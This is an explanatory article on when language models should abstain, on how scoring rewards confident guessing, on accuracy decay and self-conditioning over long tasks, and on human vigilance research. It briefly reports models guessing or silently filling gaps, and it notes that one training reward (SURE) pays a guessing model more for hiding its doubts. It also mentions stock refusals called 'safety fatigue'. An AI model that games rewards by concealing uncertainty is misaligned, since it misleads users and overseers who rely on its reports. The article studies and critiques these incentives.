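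If a model refuses because it couldn't reach 151, 151 may still be possible, and the user can try a stronger model or a computer program. A refusal on the appliance problem is different because the shipping charge is missing, and the user has to find it out.

### Why a guess scores better

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 25% chance of answering a question correctly scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Guessing would score higher on average even if the chance were 1%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring is a main reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. They examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

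A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If p is the chance of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then the expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if p − (1 − p)L > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore:

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score from a 25% guess |
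| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | above 0% | +0.25 |
| ⅓ | above 25% | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.5 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.5 |

The formula also works in reverse. To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Students have the same incentive, and some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers to counter it. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also learn outside school that bluffing has consequences, whereas developers mostly judge models by exams. Developers then use the scores to decide which models and training methods to keep. The rewards used in training can encourage guessing more directly. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model after each stage of its training, it became worse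 at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer as part of the question. They tested this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were still too confident. With a penalty of 3 or 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. Having each model answer twice, and abstain if the two answers disagreed, improved the scores at every penalty.

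### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is to give the model permission to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question) describing situations in which a model should not answer. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more wrong refusals. They doubted that it made the models better at reasoning about uncertainty, and the Countdown results suggest they were right.

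Other remedies stop the reasoning early. Liu and colleagues ran their probe while the model was working and stepped in when the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable. Abstention on the altered mathematics problems rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by one or two percentage points. The method didn't work as well when Tsvilodub and colleagues tried it on a different model and set of questions. Abstention stayed at 79%, and the model refused a third of the questions it should have answered.

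Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, went further and predicted failure before the model had written anything. Their classifier used the model's internal state after reading the question and was correct about 97% to 99% of the time on competition mathematics. When it predicted failure, the software could ask for a short outline of an approach instead of a full attempt. This method and a related one, which monitored the wording of the trace, cut token use by 63% to 94%. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may simply have learned to recognise hard problems, but that is enough to save tokens on a similar mix of problems.

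Changing the rewards used in training has produced the largest measured improvements. Guan and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which by the formula above makes refusal the better choice below 50% confidence. On its own, this did not help Qwen3-8B, which still gave a wrong answer instead of refusing on 99% of the puzzles it failed to solve. The model hardly ever refused during training, so it had almost no chance to learn that refusing scored better.

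The researchers reduced this by rewriting failed attempts to end in a refusal and adding them to the training data. The share of unsolved puzzles that got a wrong answer fell from 65.5% before training to 7%. On Sudoku, which the model had not trained on, it fell from 89% to 43%. Accuracy hardly changed on either.

Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded short reasoning. Their reward, which they call SURE, was:

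r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here a is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a trace on the appliance problem first mentions the missing charge at sentence 10. The score is about 0.92 if the model abstains after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it abstains after 40. If it answers after 40 sentences using a made-up charge, the score is 0.13.

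Four small models trained this way wrote 44% fewer tokens, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by three percentage points. Abstention improved by 17.5 percentage points according to the main results, or 14.7% according to the abstract.

The improvement in abstention probably didn't come from rewarding brevity, though. The researchers also trained models with a reward for accuracy alone, which counted a correct abstention as a success. On most kinds of unanswerable question in AbstentionBench, those models abstained 85% of the time, compared with 77% for SURE and 69% before training. The brevity term mainly shortened the traces and helped the models keep answering answerable questions. With this term, however, a wrong answer earns 0.5 if the trace never mentions the gap and less if it does, so a model that is going to guess earns more by leaving its doubts out.

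### The leading models in late 2026

The leading models are now much better at admitting that they don't know a fact. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of difficult factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The best models scored only slightly above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the scores suggest.

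Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reach their scores in very different ways. Fable gets 68% of the questions right and, since its net score is 46, about 22% wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it fails to get right. Gemini does so for only 11%, which works out at about 59% right and under 5% wrong. If their answers stayed the same, the choice of grading would decide which model looked better:

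| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

When the evidence is insufficient to answer a question, language models' results depend heavily on the task. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions about short passages, some of which the passage didn't answer. Leading models from Anthropic and Google answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%.

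*EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in satellite images. It included 12 questions with too little evidence to answer and ran each three times. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of these 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36. But on answerable questions that asked the models to recognise something in the images, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs, usually without opening an image, while Opus 5.5 abstained in 4%. Counting only correct abstentions would have missed this difference.

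*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. When the right answer was replaced with a wrong one, the models abstained only five percentage points more often on average, though the increase should have been far larger. Abstention rates differed much more between models than between questions with and without a right answer. With the right answer present, one OpenAI model never abstained and another abstained 63% of the time.

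The 2025 finding that models rarely abstain is therefore out of date for the best models, at least on some tasks. The finding that models have difficulty telling when to abstain is less dated. It is harder to judge whether reasoning training has the same effect on the best models, because Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed that effect in 2026 on open-weight models that were well behind them.

Models also still fill gaps in a question without saying so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to questions that didn't make clear what they referred to. Models stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering in only 27 cases (5.7%), and 52% of all the answers were wrong. The wrong answers sounded hardly more hesitant than wrong answers to clear questions.

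### What people miss

People also try to answer questions that have no answer. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, participants were worse at recognising unanswerable arithmetic problems than answerable ones, even though they had seen an example of each beforehand. Offering more points for a question made them somewhat more accurate, but the improvement seemed to come from the answerable questions.

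People and models made different assumptions, though. Someone asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name their own country's prime minister. That assumption draws on knowledge of the situation and is often what the questioner meant. Models tended instead to invent plausible numbers, such as a typical number of students on a campus.

People can miss quite obvious problems with a question when nobody warns them. In a demonstration called the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. When schoolchildren are told how many sheep and goats are on a ship and then asked the captain's age, they often answer with the total number of animals.

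People have some sense of when to give up on a question of fact. The feeling of knowing is psychologists' term for the sense that an answer is in memory. Someone who feels sure of knowing an actor's name will usually search for it longer than someone who has no idea. But this feeling tells us little about whether a question gives enough information to answer it. Someone can feel able to work out the saving on an appliance without noticing that they need the shipping charge.

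People can also stop too soon and end up just as wrong as a model that keeps writing. Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that there is less research on how long people think before they abstain, so their small experiment leaves many questions about people unanswered.

### What to settle before handing over a task

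Before delegating an underspecified task, a person should settle whatever the model can't work out from the material, usually a missing fact or what the person wants. In the appliance problem, the missing fact is the shipping charge. In the council's road safety report, the person might need to settle what "the most dangerous junction" means. The junction with the most accidents may be a busy roundabout where cars scrape each other, while the one with the most deaths is a quiet crossroads outside the town. The model can count accidents or deaths, but the officer has to decide which matters to the council.

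People often don't notice what they have left out, so it makes sense to first ask the model to list what information it would need and what the material doesn't provide, without attempting an answer. This request should be separate because models often identify a gap early in their reasoning and then answer anyway. The officer can then fill in what she knows and delete the items that don't matter.

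Some information will still be missing, perhaps because the police haven't released last year's figures. The officer should say in advance what the model may assume instead, and ask it to show how the result depends on that assumption. "The advertisement is cheaper if shipping costs less than $10.05" is a useful answer even when nobody knows the shipping charge.

She should also decide how bad a wrong answer would be compared with a blank. If a wrong casualty figure would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the model should leave the figure out unless it is more than 90% sure. Stating that threshold will probably make the model more cautious. But the 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues gives little reason to trust it to apply the threshold accurately, so someone still needs to check the casualty figures it provides.

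## A running sum kept for hundreds of turns

A model can make mistakes in carrying out a task even when it has exact instructions and every fact it needs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test to isolate such mistakes. They distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take), knowledge (knowing how to do each step) and execution (doing the steps). Their task supplies the plan and the knowledge, so any mistakes must come from execution.

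The model first receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In the basic version, it then gets one word per turn, adds that word's number to a running total that starts at zero, and replies with only the new total. For example, if the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

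Sinha and colleagues were responding to Shojaee and others, who argued in a 2025 paper that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Those models had followed the right plan for many steps before failing. Sinha's team suspected that the models had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

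Step accuracy is the share of steps a model gets right, given its previous total. A model that replies 58 instead of 57 and then −6 has made one mistake, because the second subtraction, from 58, is correct.

Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without error is p multiplied by itself H times. The horizon length is the H at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s:

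pᴴ = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% success rate, ln(0.5) is −0.6931. With a step accuracy of 99%, ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so H is about 69 steps. With 99.9%, ln(0.999) is −0.0010005 and H is about 693.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
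| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, H at 50% success is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can go ten times as far. A test of short questions would hardly show that improvement, since the score might only rise from 99% to 99.9%. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can look slow on short questions while it is rapid on long tasks.

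The last column matters more to someone who needs the total to be right. If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, the longest sum it has a 99% chance of completing without an error is only about ten steps.

### Why real models depart from the formula

The researchers first tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were the same at every step, failing half of the runs by turn 15 would imply about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below the model's accuracy on the first step.

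The first step is also the easiest, because adding a number to zero only requires looking it up. Models did very well when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them. They did worse when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, and even worse when they also had to look the number up. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

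Accuracy then kept falling over the turns, and even a small decline can greatly shorten a model's horizon. A model that starts at 99.9% and loses a hundredth of a percentage point each turn is still at 98.9% after 100 turns, but its horizon at 50% success is about 108 steps, instead of the 693 it would have if accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

There were two likely explanations. The conversation gets longer, and models often do worse with more text in the context window. It may also contain more and more of the model's own mistakes. Normally both happen together, so the researchers separated them by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100.

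With a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the conversation, though the totals have also grown larger by then. When they put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. This second comparison is cleaner because the conversation is equally long in every condition, and it is the evidence for self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context window.

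Using bigger models solved only the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. The researchers suggest that this comes from the way models continue a text. A few worked examples in a prompt help models for the same reason, but a page of wrong totals also serves as a set of examples and leads to more errors.

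Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the context window contains no earlier mistakes at that point. The horizon measures how long a model goes without any error, so something else must determine it, such as the growing length of the context or the difficulty of the step itself. In a job that can tolerate a few errors, self-conditioning matters after the first one, because it makes further errors more likely.

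The effect probably extends beyond sums. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotated agent failures for cases where earlier mistakes led to more. They found the pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and nobody altered the histories to test what caused the failures.

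### What reasoning changed

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the history. The software also removed their reasoning traces between turns, and the new traces did not refer to earlier answers.

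When the researchers asked ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step and left the earlier working in the conversation, accuracy still fell as the errors increased. The result for reasoning models should not be assumed to hold for mistakes within a single trace, because the study of ten reasoning models described earlier found that an abandoned line of reasoning harms what follows it.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. For this test, the researchers gave a model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

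If GPT-5's step accuracy were constant, completing 2,176 steps 80% of the time would mean making about one mistake in every 9,750 steps. This estimate is rough because the researchers ran the leading models on only 20 to 50 examples each to save money. Still, it shows that the earlier failures at 15 turns would be a misleading guide to what reasoning models can do.

Two other remedies did little. One was to have a model produce several answers and take the most common one, using as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would. The other was to tell the model to recheck its previous total before each new step. Rechecking helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

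### What a person would do with the same list

Sinha and colleagues contrast models with people, who they say typically get better at a task with practice. They didn't test people on the running sum, so there is no human horizon to compare with GPT-5's.

The claim is plausible for this task. Each word comes up about once in 100 turns, so after several hundred turns a person would know many of the numbers by heart and could stop looking them up. A model's parameters stay fixed, so it would have to keep looking them up.

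Even with practice, people also skip a word, read the number from the line below, or write 75 for 57. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, which bookkeepers have long used to trace errors. People tend to slow down after noticing a mistake, but this doesn't reliably make their next answer more accurate. Hours of adding would also cause mental fatigue, which is a separate problem from having wrong totals on the page.

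### Whether "cognitive fatigue" is a good name

A model whose output gets worse as it goes on looks rather like a tired person. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), takes up this comparison. It proposes a Fatigue Index that software can calculate after every token from three signals inside the model.

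- Attention to the prompt is the share of the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to different earlier tokens, that goes to the original instructions.
- Drift is the distance between the model's internal state now and its state at the end of the prompt.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Very low entropy often goes with repetitive text.

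The index converts each signal to a penalty from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

FI = 0.40 × a + 0.35 × e + 0.25 × d

Here a is 1 minus the share of attention on the prompt, and d is the drift as a fraction of a fixed maximum. The entropy penalty e is zero while entropy is between 3.8 and 5.0, and grows as entropy moves further outside that range. Suppose a quarter of the attention is on the prompt, entropy has dropped to 1.9, and drift is at half its maximum. Then a is 0.75, e and d are both 0.5, and the index is 0.30 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.60.

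The researchers compared nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but ran most of their tests on one, OPT-2.7B. It produced 27,405 answers to questions from three standard sets. The index correlated with the amount of repetition in an output at 0.82 to 0.86. On one set, the index ranked a badly repetitive output above a less repetitive one 97.6% of the time.

Entropy alone did so 95.4% of the time, so the other two signals added little, partly because repetition and low entropy are closely related. Attention to the prompt, which has the largest weight in the formula, did so only 30.7% of the time, worse than chance. Marwah and colleagues give it that weight because they regard it as the most direct sign that a model is following instructions, but this test doesn't support the choice.

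Results were less consistent across models of different sizes. Below 3 billion parameters, models trained to follow instructions deteriorated sooner than the base models they came from. At around 7 billion, the instruction-trained models did better. At 13 billion, Llama-2-13B-Chat repeatedly gave stock refusals, which the paper calls "safety fatigue". The models also differed in design and training data, so size may not be the reason.

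The index has more basic problems as a measure of tiredness. The outputs were at most 120 tokens long, or about 90 words, and the index rose most sharply within the first five tokens, or about four words, which is too early for tiredness to set in. When the input was long, almost no attention went to the prompt even at the start of the output, before the model had written anything that could tire it. Part of this is arithmetic, because attention weights add up to 1 and more text leaves less for each token.

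Human fatigue builds up over hours of effort and eases with rest, whereas the deterioration that Marwah and colleagues measured depends on the text in the context window and would disappear as soon as that text was cleared. They describe "fatigue" as an analogy and make no claim about experience. Their index may be useful for detecting repetitive text in small open models, but it is not evidence that models need rest.

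### Better on some days than others?

People also work better at some times of day than others. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in GPT-4o. The researchers asked one fixed version of the model the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The 6,930 answers scored an average of 0.63 out of 1, with no overall upward or downward trend.

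They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular cycles of different lengths, and found six cycles, including one close to a week and others of about 21 and 31 hours. A daily rhythm that changes between weekdays and weekends should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours instead of exactly 24, so the 21-hour cycle fits well and the 31-hour cycle only loosely. The researchers attribute about 20% of the variation in the average scores to the six cycles, which together could move the score by 0.14 from lowest to highest.

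Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load causes the rhythm. More people use these models during working hours, and to cope with the demand a company might shorten prompts or send requests to a quantized copy, which stores its parameters less precisely and costs less to run. Either could make answers worse. This is a guess, since Tschisgale and Wulff couldn't observe OpenAI's servers. They propose running the same test with a model on a private computer, where the rhythm should disappear if load is the cause.

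The rhythm may not be real. The analysis tested around 88 frequencies separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so random noise alone would produce about four false alarms. Chance alone would also give the averages of ten such answers a standard deviation of about 0.082, and the paper's figures imply about 0.083, which leaves little variation for time of day to explain. The study covers only one question and one model. It gives good reason to repeat an important test on several days, but only weak reason to avoid particular times, such as Monday afternoons.

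### Tasks that take a person a week

The models in the running-sum experiment date from 2025. More recent evidence on long work comes mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and uses a different kind of horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

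By this definition, the running sum isn't a long task. Adding 2,176 numbers at five seconds each would take one person about three hours, but ten people could each add a tenth of the list and combine their subtotals. METR excludes work that can be split up this easily. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what someone has already tried.

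*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

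Horizons have probably grown partly because models now repair some of their mistakes, which the formula for horizon length assumes they never do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual steps. It attributes the growth in horizons up to then mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. If a model gets 99% of steps right but repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake. Its horizon then goes from 69 steps to about 693 without any improvement in its accuracy on individual steps.

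The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks in the old test were hard enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

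A 50% success rate is also a low standard for handing over a week's work. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. The risk is less even in practice. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager may therefore learn more from trying a few examples of a particular job than from the average success rate.

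The time horizons are also a weaker guide to work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

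Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating that METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI. He estimated the METR horizons by converting scores from another index, so the ratio is shaky, but its direction agrees with Hong's result.

### Starting afresh

When a long conversation goes wrong, the simplest remedy is to start a new one. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this by letting Gemma3-12B see only the most recent turns of the running sum. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept the sum correct. A short window removes old mistakes and reduces the amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

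It worked because each new total depends only on the last one and the next word. Debugging is different, because an agent that forgets what it tried yesterday may try it again. Even in the running sum, a fresh start doesn't correct a wrong total. If the last visible figure is 58 when it should be 57, every later total will be off by one.

Summaries have the same weakness. A summary might state as fact that the total after 300 words is 4,112, even if that is wrong, and it leaves out the earlier turns needed to check the figure. An external record is safer. If the software saves each word, its number and the new total in a file, a person or a program can check any line against the one before and restart from the last correct one.

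Regular checks can save many steps. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, a model has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, so it would need an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 2,700 steps. If a reliable check follows every 100 steps and the model repeats any block that fails, each attempt at a block has a 90% chance of being right, and the whole job takes about 1,100 steps on average. Starting afresh every 100 steps without the check would not correct any errors.

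### When to use ordinary code

Nobody should use a language model to keep a running sum. One line of Python does it:

`total = sum(values[word] for word in words)`

The program's thousandth step is as reliable as its first, so it gives the right answer for ten million words as well as for ten. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools can take over this kind of execution, but they add that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that a model must still execute reliably to call the right tool at each step.

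Code is the better choice when someone can state the rule completely and the data arrive in a predictable form. The council's ten years of accident records probably meet both conditions. A model can write a program that totals them by junction, and the officer can check it on a few junctions she has counted by hand. The program applies the same rule to every year, so this check tests the rule for all ten. If the model did the additions itself, checking a few would give her little evidence about the others. She still has to look for records that the program reads wrongly, such as those that list one junction under two names.

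The 600 residents' letters need both a model and software. Deciding whether a letter is mainly about speeding or parking takes some judgement, so a model can choose the label, but it shouldn't also keep the tally. The software can send each letter in a separate request, with the same written list of labels, and count the results. A wrong label then puts one letter in the wrong column and doesn't affect the letters after it.

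## Watching a long record for rare events

Keeping a running sum requires a response at every step, but someone watching a radar screen may have nothing to report for hours and then only a few seconds to notice a target. During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

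### Mackworth's clock

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes a test whose main results Mackworth published in 1948. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. It moved one step every second, but 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, it skipped a step, and the volunteers had to report the skip.

Some volunteers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that this early fall was about 10% and that a slower decline followed over the rest of the two hours. Volunteers who took the break recovered completely.

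Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this had no effect. The telephone message may therefore have helped by interrupting the monotony rather than through its content.

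### What changes when people miss more signals

A watcher who reports fewer skips may have become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. The watcher may instead have adopted a stricter criterion and stopped reporting doubtful cases. Or the watcher may have lapses, looking elsewhere or thinking about something else when a skip occurs.

Signal detection theory tries to separate sensitivity from the criterion by counting false alarms as well as hits:

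d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of signals that the watcher reports, F is the share of ordinary events wrongly reported as signals, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better sensitivity. Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 84% of the skips on Mackworth's clock and later reports 74%:

| Possible change | Skips reported | False alarms in 20 minutes | d′ |
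| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (start of the watch) | 84% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Stricter criterion | 74% | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 74% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Not watching 12% of the time | 74% | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The explanations predict false-alarm counts that differ by about one in 20 minutes. If a watcher already makes no false alarms, a stricter criterion can't reduce them, so the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Lapses also look very much like lost sensitivity.

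Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on this problem. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later challenged such findings with a task in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. When the list included other animals, people made enough false alarms to measure the criterion properly. When the targets were compared with these similar words, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that many reported losses of sensitivity may be artefacts, but think dismissing them all would go too far.

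### Why attention declines

The main explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replace it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, and others where lack of sleep made it worse. But theorists often don't define this "resource", and the effect of the telephone message is hard to explain this way, since a few words of encouragement shouldn't restore a depleted supply of attention.

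According to mind-wandering theories, the task is too dull, so attention drifts to other thoughts. People report more of these thoughts as a task goes on, and some perform better when the task is more varied. These theories explain the telephone message more easily than the steeper decline on hard tasks. One experiment found that performance declined when mental load was low or high, but not when it was moderate. That would reconcile the two theories, but the result doesn't always replicate.

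A third explanation for the decline is that people's priorities change. According to the opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing. This resembles the stopping rule for puzzles, with the lost alternatives counted as a reason to stop. If so, incentives should help, and *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that they can. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback also helped, though how much depended on people's cognitive ability. However, Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards during a watch have improved performance only for a short time.

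These theories are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. All three can explain why breaks help. The theories differ more on whether to make a monotonous job easier or more interesting, and the evidence on that is inconclusive.

### Missing things because they are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

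In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but low motivation is unlikely to explain the clinic's higher miss rate, because the radiologists there thought they were reading real patients' scans.

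*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, probably an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects and some unpublished results may be missing. The shift was bigger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because being told "correct" after hundreds of empty displays teaches them to expect another one.

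This may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe evidence that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. So some of what looks like tiredness on Mackworth's clock could be people adjusting to a signal rate of 1%.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every case.

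### Experts who set their own pace

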